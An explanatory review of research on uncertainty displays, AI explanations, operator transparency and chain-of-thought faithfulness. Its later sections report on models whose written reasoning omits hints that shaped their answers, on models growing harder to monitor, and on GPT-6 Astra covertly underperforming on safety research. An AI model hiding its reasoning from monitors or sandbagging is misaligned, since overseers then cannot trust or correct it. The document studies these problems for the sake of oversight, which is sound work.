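The display also took up attention. Before the takeover request, drivers spent about 12% of their time looking at it, time they could have spent watching the road. They solved fewer search tasks than the other group, even in clear air, and reported more effort. In a doctoral thesis, Kunze (2019) later tested a display designed for peripheral vision, which required fewer glances and less effort than the heartbeat display.

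The car failed only once, when its displayed uncertainty was at the maximum, so the experiment tested only a correct warning. Kunze and colleagues did not test a failure in clear weather, where a driver who has learned to relax when the heartbeat is slow might react worse than one with no display.

A driver who is absorbed in something else may also gain nothing from a display. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) studied 215 people who watched entertaining videos in a simulator on a head-up display, which projects images into the driver's forward view. For one group, bars beside the video grew and changed from green to red as the car's uncertainty rose. This group monitored the road less well than people who had only the video.

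Another group saw no bars, but whenever the car's uncertainty was high, the car replaced the video picture with the message "check environment" while the sound continued. After such interruptions, people began to alternate between watching the video and the road, and they did so even more when the bars warned them that an interruption was coming. So the bars helped when combined with interruptions, even though they hurt in another arrangement. Interrupting the video doesn't change how the car drives, so by the removal test the interruption is supplemental to the driving, even though it is much harder to ignore than a gauge.

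An early alert is another way to give drivers time. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, ran an online simulation with 60 people. Some scenarios included an alert before the takeover request, and participants rated these higher for notice time and preparedness and found it slightly easier to switch tasks. Ratings of preparedness are weaker evidence than the time to collision measured in the fog experiment.

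In two 2013 studies, uncertainty displays improved drivers' responses to automation failures but had opposite effects on trust. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) found in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* that a symbol of an uncertain face raised trust and lengthened the time to collision when the automation failed. Helldin and colleagues (2013) showed uncertainty as seven bars. Their drivers took over faster than a control group but, as Gerber and colleagues note, trusted the car less.

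### What people infer from a language model's wording

Language models usually answer without a confidence display, so people have to judge a model's confidence from its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared those judgements with the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, all much weaker than current models, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

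The models gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates did so only 59% to 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. On multiple-choice questions, people also tended to overestimate how reliable the answers were. The models' probabilities thus contained useful information that the written explanations did not convey.

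In a second experiment, the researchers had the models explain each answer in a style that was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the probability the model gave that answer. People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Writing "I am sure" can therefore raise people's confidence in an answer to which the model gave a low probability.

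Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching wording to the model's probability by keeping only the responses in which the two happened to match. In that subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This result is a simulation from existing responses, and nobody in the study used a system that chose its wording this way.

Better judgements of confidence might not have led to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants submitted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The participants lacked specialist knowledge, so a low-confidence warning would often have given them reason to doubt an answer they couldn't improve without another source of information.

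### Uncertainty in parts of an answer

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 participants to each answer eight hard medical questions with help from a language model, GPT-4o mini, which was right on four of them. Participants could also consult other sources by following links in the model's responses or searching the web. Three groups also saw the model's uncertainty, either as one score for the whole response, as a score for each reasoning step, or as shading on each word.

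| Display | Agreed with the model | Final answer right | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Whole response | 66% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 67% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73% | 65% | 4.16 |

None of the displays changed accuracy significantly. Scores for the whole response and for reasoning steps lowered people's confidence in their own answers but did not lead them to check more. With scores for reasoning steps, people followed links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%.

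The researchers suggest that these participants felt able to judge the response from the display. If so, they relied on scores from the same model that produced the response instead of checking it independently. Such scores are often too high when the answer is wrong, and the researchers deliberately did not select responses for the quality of their scores. The display could therefore have discouraged checking on some of the questions that most needed it.

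Shading each word raised agreement with the model by about 6 percentage points, whether the model was right or wrong. People rejected 11% of its right answers instead of 17%, but corrected only 43% of its wrong ones instead of 48%. The gain and the loss in accuracy almost cancelled out because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of right and wrong responses.

The same change in behaviour would help with a more accurate model. If the model were right 90% of the time and people's rates stayed the same, the shading would raise joint accuracy from 79% to 84%. Both are below the 90% the model would achieve alone.

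## Do explanations and plan displays improve what people do?

From a confidence score alone, a person can judge how likely a decision is to be wrong, but not where the mistake might be. Designers add explanations and plan displays to help people find it. On average, explanations have improved people's accuracy very little beyond what they achieve by seeing the agent's answer alone. Explanations seem to help when checking them is much quicker than redoing the task. Displays for robot operators have a better record, although reading them takes attention that an operator may need elsewhere.

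### Explanations of single decisions

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people it advised and would have done better deciding alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that persuades people to accept more of its advice improves their results, whether or not they understand the advice.

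Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. Most of the review explanations highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer, which were identified by a post hoc method called LIME. For the logic questions, a researcher prepared short written arguments.

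On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they also saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which is better than either people or the AI alone. Adding highlighted words as an explanation made no significant difference, with accuracy at 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled. People seem to have taken an explanation as a reason to agree. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, and the researchers suspect that participants learned to ignore the AI after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

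Accuracy did not improve significantly when a researcher hand-picked the most convincing phrases for the explanations. The team also tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was below about 89%. This threshold was a sensible place to encourage doubt because the AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews below it and 24 of the 25 above it. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but they still had to work out the right answer, and their final accuracy hardly changed.

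Later experiments that used language models to write explanations have had similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and did not meaningfully change accuracy. The most persuasive version also slowed people down.

In a small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants saw the AI's answer and then an explanation. After they read the explanation, their accuracy stayed at 34% when the AI was wrong and fell from 65% to 62% when it was right.

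### Pooled results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (team's average score − baseline's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

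If people's scores typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.2 is a difference of 2 points.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team against the better of the two, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Team against the better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

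On average, teams did better than unaided people but worse than the better partner would have done alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed these results. They depended more on which partner was better at the task.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73% accurate on two tasks. People were 55% accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews on their own, and only 69% accurate when working with the AI. At identifying birds, they were 81% accurate on their own and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

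The result for explanations is weaker evidence than it may appear, because it comes mostly from comparing experiments that also differed in tasks, participants and AI systems. Results also varied widely between experiments, so a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers found signs that experiments in which teams beat unaided people were more likely to be published, which would make the 0.64 figure too high. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better partner.

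*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments on explainable AI (XAI) that compared separate groups of people, some given only the AI's answer and others given an explanation as well. Across about 7,700 participants, explanations improved performance by a *g* of 0.09, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, the standard deviation was 5 to 6 percentage points, so an improvement of that size would be about half a point, or one more correct decision in 200. Compared with no help, an AI answer with an explanation improved performance by a *g* of 0.52, so most of that gain seems to come from the answer.

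Even 0.09 may be too high, because less rigorous studies found larger benefits. The average was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that point to important features, show similar examples, or describe what would have changed the answer. Only some of the groups without explanations saw a confidence score, so the average doesn't show how much an explanation helps people who already see such a score.

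An average close to zero can also hide harm to some users. *Knowing (Not) to Know* cites studies in which explanations led people into reasoning errors or encouraged them to look for confirmation.

### Learning when to believe an explanation

Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) that most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. In a typical experiment, people had no practice, judged about 30 cases in one session and never found out which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included a condition with this feedback. The table covers the results in which people saw explanations.

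| Did people learn the right answers? | Number of results | *g* against the better of people and AI | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Yes | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

This is plausible in theory, because people may be unable to tell a good explanation from a bad one until they have seen how often similar explanations accompany right answers. But the second row contains few results, its interval includes zero, and none of the experiments varied only the feedback.

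Bansal and colleagues' experiment, part of the same dataset, also suggests caution. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right, and the teams did better than either the person or the AI alone. However, so did teams that saw only the AI's answer and confidence, so explanations cannot account for the success.

Feedback is often harder to get outside a laboratory. A supervisor who approves one route never finds out how the other would have gone, and a bank learns little about whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan.

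### When checking is quicker than doing the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) attributes the disappointing results to the effort of checking an answer. People weigh that effort against the benefit of getting the answer right, though not always consciously. In many experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to read it carefully.

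The invented example below shows how this works for someone solving a maze. The AI is right 80% of the time, and a right answer is worth 100 seconds of the user's effort. Users who find that the AI is wrong must solve the maze themselves. The last three columns give the average value of each choice, in seconds, after subtracting the time it takes.

| Maze and explanation | Time to solve alone | Time to check the explanation | Accept without checking | Solve alone | Check the explanation |
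|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, highlighted path | 10 s | 5 s | 80 | 90 | 93 |
| Large maze, highlighted path | 60 s | 5 s | 80 | 40 | 83 |
| Large maze, written directions | 60 s | 30 s | 80 | 40 | 58 |

The explanation prevents overreliance only in the second row. In the small maze, the user would have caught the AI's mistakes without an explanation, and following the written directions takes too long to be worthwhile. In general, checking is better than accepting when

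value of a right answer × chance that the AI is wrong > average time spent on checking and correcting.

In the last row, the average time is 42 seconds, so checking is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth more than 210 seconds.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these ideas in five studies with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits was the true one, and the AI was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, the screen highlighted a path to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

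In the first study, explanations reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The researchers had also expected a reduction at 25 by 25, so their theory predicted the direction of the effect better than the maze size at which it would appear. In later studies, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for right ones.

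A maze is a favourable case for explanations because anyone can check whether the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and if it does, the answer must be right. Highlighted words in a beer review give less assurance, because a reader can agree that "delicious" is positive and still not know whether the reviewer liked the beer overall. A robot's route on a map is more like the maze, since an operator who knows a road is closed can see at once whether the route uses it.

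### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also change the procedure so that people can't accept an answer automatically, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos call such methods "cognitive forcing functions" in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In their study, these methods reduced overreliance significantly compared with simply showing explanations, but people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction could easily reject the one that produced the best decisions.

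Cognitive forcing also made people accept fewer of the AI's right answers, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people must catch nine more percentage points of its mistakes to offset each extra percentage point of its right answers they reject. People who enjoy demanding mental work also benefited more, so the method may do least for those most inclined to accept an answer without thinking.

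Leaving out part of the explanation is a gentler way to make people think. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network, and 210 others corrected spelling and grammar. They received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions.

Forced reflection is better suited to decisions that can wait another minute, such as whether to approve a loan, than to those a driver must make with seven seconds to avoid a stopped vehicle.

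### Three levels of information for operators

An operator who supervises a robot or vehicle has to follow a plan as it unfolds. Designers of operator displays often use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. It builds on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness as knowing what is happening, understanding why, and anticipating what comes next. The examples use the convoy from Israelsen and Ahmed's survey, with invented figures.

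- **Level 1, current state and plan:** the vehicle is on the north road and plans to leave by the east exit.
- **Level 2, reasoning:** it avoided a shorter road because a sensor there reported the pursuer.
- **Level 3, projected outcome and uncertainty:** it expects to reach the exit in 12 minutes, with an 85% chance of avoiding the pursuer.

A level 3 display normally includes the other two levels. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scheme but recommends changing the level to suit the situation. An operator who is planning a mission or doing an unfamiliar task may need the reasoning and the forecast. During a fast manoeuvre or a familiar task, the current state may be enough. The paper bases these recommendations on earlier research and does not test them in an experiment of its own.

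Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested all three levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. Its first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Participants made better decisions and trusted the agent more as the display added reasoning and then projections, but they did not take longer or report a heavier workload.

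*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments. More transparency tended to improve operators' awareness and performance without adding to their workload, both when they responded to an agent's proposals and when they supervised it. The results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had integrated the information into the main display.

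These displays may look more useful than explanations partly because Mercado and colleagues' agent made many mistakes and participants had information they could use to catch them. A display that helped operators catch another 20% of this agent's mistakes would prevent 7.5 wrong decisions per 100 missions, compared with 0.2 for the 99% accurate agent in the earlier example.

### The operator's time

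Adding a level to a display may take the agent almost no computing time if its planner has already produced the information, but the operator still has to read it. Suppose an operator supervises six vehicles, and each proposes a new plan every two minutes. The reading times below are invented.

| Information shown | Reading time per plan | Reading time every two minutes | Share of the operator's time |
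|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 5 s | 30 s | 25% |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 12 s | 72 s | 60% |
| Levels 1 to 3 | 20 s | 120 s | 100% |

With all three levels, the operator has no time left to watch the vehicles or talk to anyone. The operator would probably start skipping parts of the display, and might skip an important one. An experiment in which people considered one plan at a time could miss this problem, because the display only becomes a burden when there are several plans to consider at once.

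Designers can reduce the burden by always showing level 1 and showing the other levels only on request or when a plan changes in an important way. Showing them on request depends on the operator realising that something needs checking. Showing them when the plan changes requires the agent to identify important changes correctly.

### Showing which object a robot thinks its user wants

A recent experiment on shared control suggests that a very simple display can be enough. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, had 25 people steer a robot arm with a joystick while the robot estimated which object they wanted and helped them reach it. The robot used the same software to make its estimates and blend its movement with the user's in every assisted condition. Only the feedback changed:

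- **Simple visual:** a tablet showed a box around the object the robot considered most likely.
- **Detailed visual:** the tablet showed boxes around all the objects, with names and confidence scores.
- **Simple spoken:** a voice named the likeliest object whenever the robot's estimate changed.
- **Detailed spoken:** the voice named every object with a confidence above 40% and gave the figure.

Participants also used the same robot without feedback and steered the arm without help. Their two tasks were putting groceries on shelves and sorting recycling from a more cluttered table.

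All four kinds of feedback significantly increased the share of time the robot had identified the right object, and reduced how often its estimate changed. They did not differ significantly on either measure, so adding confidence scores to the name of the most likely object brought no measurable improvement. The feedback was supplemental because, given the same camera images and joystick movements, the robot would have made the same estimate without it. Its estimates improved because people who could see or hear its mistakes steered differently.

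Only the simple visual display raised trust significantly, and only in the sorting task, where it rose from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. After each task, participants chose the version they preferred.

| Version | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Simple visual | 24% | 48% |
| Detailed visual | 52% | 16% |
| Simple spoken | 12% | 16% |
| Detailed spoken | 0% | 8% |
| Robot's help without feedback | 8% | 4% |
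| No help from the robot | 4% | 8% |

People liked confidence scores when there was little else to look at, but a single box was the most popular choice for the cluttered table. One participant ignored the labels and numbers while sorting. Another found the detailed speech so distracting that they couldn't concentrate. Users can glance at a screen when convenient but can't control the timing of speech. Still, a few people preferred short spoken messages because they could keep their eyes on the arm.

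The experiment did not establish whether people finished sooner, so this feedback is difficult to compare with the legible motion in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The legible motion lengthened each trip by 12% but needed no screen. A box on a tablet lets the robot take the direct path, but the user has to look away from the arm to see it. A fair test would give the same users both methods on the same task and include people with motor impairments, who have the most to gain from such robots.

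### Raw readings

The most supplemental displays show readings the agent has not interpreted, such as wheel speed, battery voltage or sensor alarms. They are easy to add to an existing machine, but they leave nearly all the interpretation to the user. To infer from a high speedometer reading that the convoy vehicle is stuck, an operator must know that the speedometer measures how fast the wheels turn, learn from another source that the vehicle has not moved, and rule out a faulty instrument.

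Alarms are harder to interpret. Suppose the pursuer is on a particular road 5% of the time, and a sensor there detects the pursuer in 90% of the checks when the pursuer is present but gives a false alarm in 10% of the checks when the road is clear. In 1,000 checks, the sensor gives 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so the chance that the pursuer is there after an alarm is only 32%. An untrained supervisor might assume it is 90%. The vehicle's planner already calculates the 32% figure, so the display could show it.

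Raw readings have an important advantage: they don't depend on the agent's assumptions. If the pursuer has moved and now spends half its time on that road, an alarm means a 90% chance that it is there, but a planner using the old assumption would still calculate 32%. A supervisor who has heard about the move and can see the alarm could work out that the danger is much greater. This would be harder with only the processed figure, because the screen shows neither the alarm nor the assumption behind the calculation.

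To use that advantage, operators need training in what each instrument measures, how it fails and how common the danger is. They also need practice with prompt and accurate feedback, which Berger and colleagues identify as a condition for learning well. Ordinary work may not provide such feedback, because after a quiet trip a convoy supervisor seldom finds out whether an alarm was false or the pursuer was nearby and did nothing. In a simulator, an instructor can show after every alarm where the pursuer was. Every new operator would need this training, and experienced ones would need some of it again whenever engineers replaced a sensor.

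## Is a language model's written reasoning part of its decision or an addition to it?

Many agents built on language models write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer or act. This text looks like an explanation, but the model can also use it to work out the answer. Whether it is integral depends on the model and the task. A model may need the text to solve a hard problem but give the same answer to an easier one without it. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing anything down, so the text is becoming less integral.

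### When a model needs the text

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad. The model writes down an intermediate result, then reads it back as input for the next step. To multiply 47 by 68, for example, it might write that 47 × 60 is 2,820 and 47 × 8 is 376, then add them to get 3,196. If the model can't do the whole calculation in one step, deleting those lines changes its answer, so the text is integral. If it could have given 3,196 immediately, the same lines work like a post hoc explanation.

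Developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer, not for the text that precedes it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares this text to the network's internal activations, which training also shapes only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. Because this process doesn't require the text to inform a reader, the text can be essential to the answer and still omit something the reader would want to know.

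### Deleting and altering the reasoning

Reading the text does not reveal whether the model needed it, so researchers interfere with it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses three versions of the removal test, partly modelled on work by Lanham and colleagues (2023):

- Have the model answer without any reasoning, and compare its accuracy.
- Replace the reasoning with "...", and check whether the answer changes.
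- Insert a mistake that implies the opposite answer, and check whether the model follows it.

Inserting a mistake into a model's written reasoning can give a misleading result about whether the model uses that reasoning. According to *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models tend to follow an answer stated in the text even when it conflicts with their own correct computation. If the altered text ends with a wrong answer, a model that repeats it may have copied the last line without using the steps above it. Researchers therefore need to vary where the answer appears.

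Some steps may also matter when others do not. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), researchers replaced one selected type of step with text of the same length from another problem. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant. Replacing other steps lowered accuracy significantly more. But on one set of logic problems, where each step depends closely on earlier ones, replacing the selected steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

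To check a test of whether written reasoning is integral, researchers need a model whose reasoning they know to be post hoc. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training such a model on questions that included the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to support it. A test that classified this model's reasoning as integral would be unreliable.

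### Reasoning that loses its influence during training

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how reinforcement learning changes the role of the text. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on 40 tasks, including geometry problems and matrix manipulation, and rewarded it only for right answers. They cut its reasoning off at every point, made it answer immediately, and calculated

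causal importance = average over all cut-off points of *JS*(*p*<sub>k</sub>, *p*<sub>T</sub>).

Here *p*<sub>k</sub> is the probability of the answer after the first *k* tokens of reasoning, and *p*<sub>T</sub> is its probability after all of them. *JS*, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much the two probabilities differ and is zero when they are equal. The scores below use base-2 logarithms and are for an invented model that gives its answer a final probability of 95%.

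| Probability of the answer when the text is cut short | Causal importance |
|---|---|
| 25% for the first nine-tenths of the text, then 95% | 0.38 |
| 25% for the first tenth, then 95% | 0.04 |
| 90% until the very end | less than 0.01 |

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. Yu and colleagues conclude that when the score is near zero, the model has effectively settled on its answer before it starts to reason. A score below 0.1 is weaker evidence of this. In the second row, the answer depends on the first tenth of the model's text, so deleting all the text could change the answer even though the score is only 0.04.

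A second measure, sufficiency, concerns the reader. The researchers removed any statement of the answer from the text and gave the rest to another language model, with and without the original question. If that model gave the same answer both times, they counted the reasoning as sufficient. Sufficiency fell on 17 tasks. The test is lenient because the text can pass with steps missing, so a very low score suggests the text is too vague to check.

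Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Where accuracy rose by less, they tended to fall. The researchers suspected that the model was learning many of these tasks without using its reasoning, so they trained another version to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, this version did about as well as the first or better.

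That comparison applies the removal test to the model's design, whereas cutting off the text applies it to a finished model. A finished model might do badly without its text only because it was never trained to answer directly. Training a second version to answer directly avoids this problem but takes more computing. Yu and colleagues also studied models with up to 7 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards, so their counts do not show how often a leading model's reasoning is integral.

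### Does the text name what influenced the answer?

The removal test cannot show whether the reasoning is complete. A model might need its written reasoning to do the arithmetic but not mention that a remark in the question affected its choice. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) found that examples in a prompt could bias a model's answers without the bias appearing in its reasoning. For instance, if the right answer to every example is option A, a model may begin to favour A and justify the choice on other grounds.

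In later studies, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a misleading hint, such as a note that an expert prefers option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the note. Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models from Anthropic and DeepSeek this way in 2025. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the models' reasoning acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time.

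*Lie to Me* (2026) compared the reasoning with the answer that follows it. The table shows the three models with the widest gaps.

| Model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint | Answer acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

Someone who read only these models' answers would almost never learn about the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports a separate keyword analysis that found a smaller but still large gap, at 87.5% for reasoning and 28.6% for answers. The explanation in an answer is therefore a poor substitute for the reasoning, yet many users see little else. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions examined in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* contained any separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters.

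The percentages also depend on how researchers count an acknowledgement. Two automatic methods in *Lie to Me* gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. The gap was largest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. A model can mention the user's opinion without indicating that it affected the answer, and a keyword search may count that mention as an acknowledgement. A difference of 10 percentage points between studies may therefore come from the counting method.

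*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) instead marks which earlier steps logically support each step of a text, then estimates how much the model's choice of words depends on those steps and how much on the rest of the text. The unfaithful share is the fraction that depends on the rest, so if the total dependence is 5 bits of information and the supporting steps account for 4, the share is 20%. A larger share at the final answer went with greater uncertainty about that answer, but had no consistent relationship with whether it was right. The calculation takes the question as given, so it would not detect the use of a hint in the question that the reasoning doesn't acknowledge.

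Written reasoning that matches a model's internal concepts doesn't necessarily affect its answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) tested this in a 2-billion-parameter model. On science questions, 52% of texts with a better-than-median match had an above-median effect on the answer, compared with 48% of the others. In one example, the reasoning pointed to option B, but the model answered D.

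### What readable reasoning costs

Monitorability is how well an observer, often another language model, can identify important aspects of what a model is doing, such as whether its actions will cause harm. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues developed tests for it and found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which presents the same work, points out that developers can often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it needs more computation to run. OpenAI calls this extra computation the "monitorability tax".

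The size of the tax depends on how much more the smaller model has to write. Computing per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so

relative cost = (small model's parameters × its tokens) ÷ (large model's parameters × its tokens).

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and one with 20 billion needs 8,000. The smaller model uses 60% more computing, a small increase compared with weight-sparse transformers, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much. But its reasoning also takes longer to read. At three words for every four tokens and 240 words a minute, a person would need 25 minutes to read it, compared with about 3 minutes for the larger model's. Reading every text is therefore practical only for another model, which can alert a person to the few that matter.

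Making a model's reasoning easier to check can also reduce its accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. This made the model somewhat less accurate than training for correctness alone, which had made its solutions harder for people to check.

Later results suggest that this loss is avoidable, at least in small models. When Yu and colleagues rewarded causal importance and sufficiency as well as right answers, both measures improved and accuracy matched that of ordinary training. A small amount of training on good written examples before reinforcement learning also raised both measures, but someone has to supply the examples. Liu, Zhang and Lei improved the properties they targeted without lowering accuracy, and their training method avoids directly calculating the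 measures that require a lot of computation.

None of these later results shows that people catch more mistakes. Yu and colleagues used a language model as the reader, and Liu, Zhang and Lei measured relationships between steps. A text can have high causal importance and still contain a wrong step, since the model may rely on that step. Experiments with users are needed to test whether better scores improve joint performance, like the experiments on explanations, which found a very small average benefit.

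Another proposal, *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, changes the network so that the model can stop computing partway through its layers. Training pushes it to stop early, so it has to do more of the work in its written text. If the method works, the model should keep its capability but would presumably write more. This feature is integral by design, because removing the training pressure would change where the model does its computation.

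### Models that need less text

OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied monitorability indirectly, through how much a model can do without written reasoning and how far it can control what that reasoning contains. The first rises as models get better at predicting text in their initial training, and some architectural changes raise it further. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can raise the second. OpenAI acknowledges that both indicators are imperfect.

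*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a December 2026 post by draganover, collects further evidence that models better at predicting text are also better at working without written reasoning. This trend is hard to avoid because developers aim for better text prediction in initial training.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, similarly reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

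One of AISI's tests measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without written working. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model tested. Under the removal test, written working on a 20-minute problem could therefore have been integral for every earlier model tested but unnecessary for GPT-6 Astra.

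OpenAI's own documents fit this pattern. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model was harder to monitor than earlier ones on the company's standard tests. In November 2026, OpenAI also described sessions in which the model did poor work on safety research. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company as saying that the reasoning in most of those sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform.

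AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The monitorability tax may also rise. If the best models need little text for a task, developers who want informative reasoning may have to use a much weaker model and have it generate much more text.

### Reports that agents write about their own work

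A coding agent may read files, edit them and run programs, then write a closing report. The report is supplemental to that session's work, like a confidence figure that a model states after its answer, because deleting it cannot change actions the agent has already taken. A plan that the agent writes beforehand is harder to classify, because it stays in the text the model reads while working, and removing it might change what the agent does.

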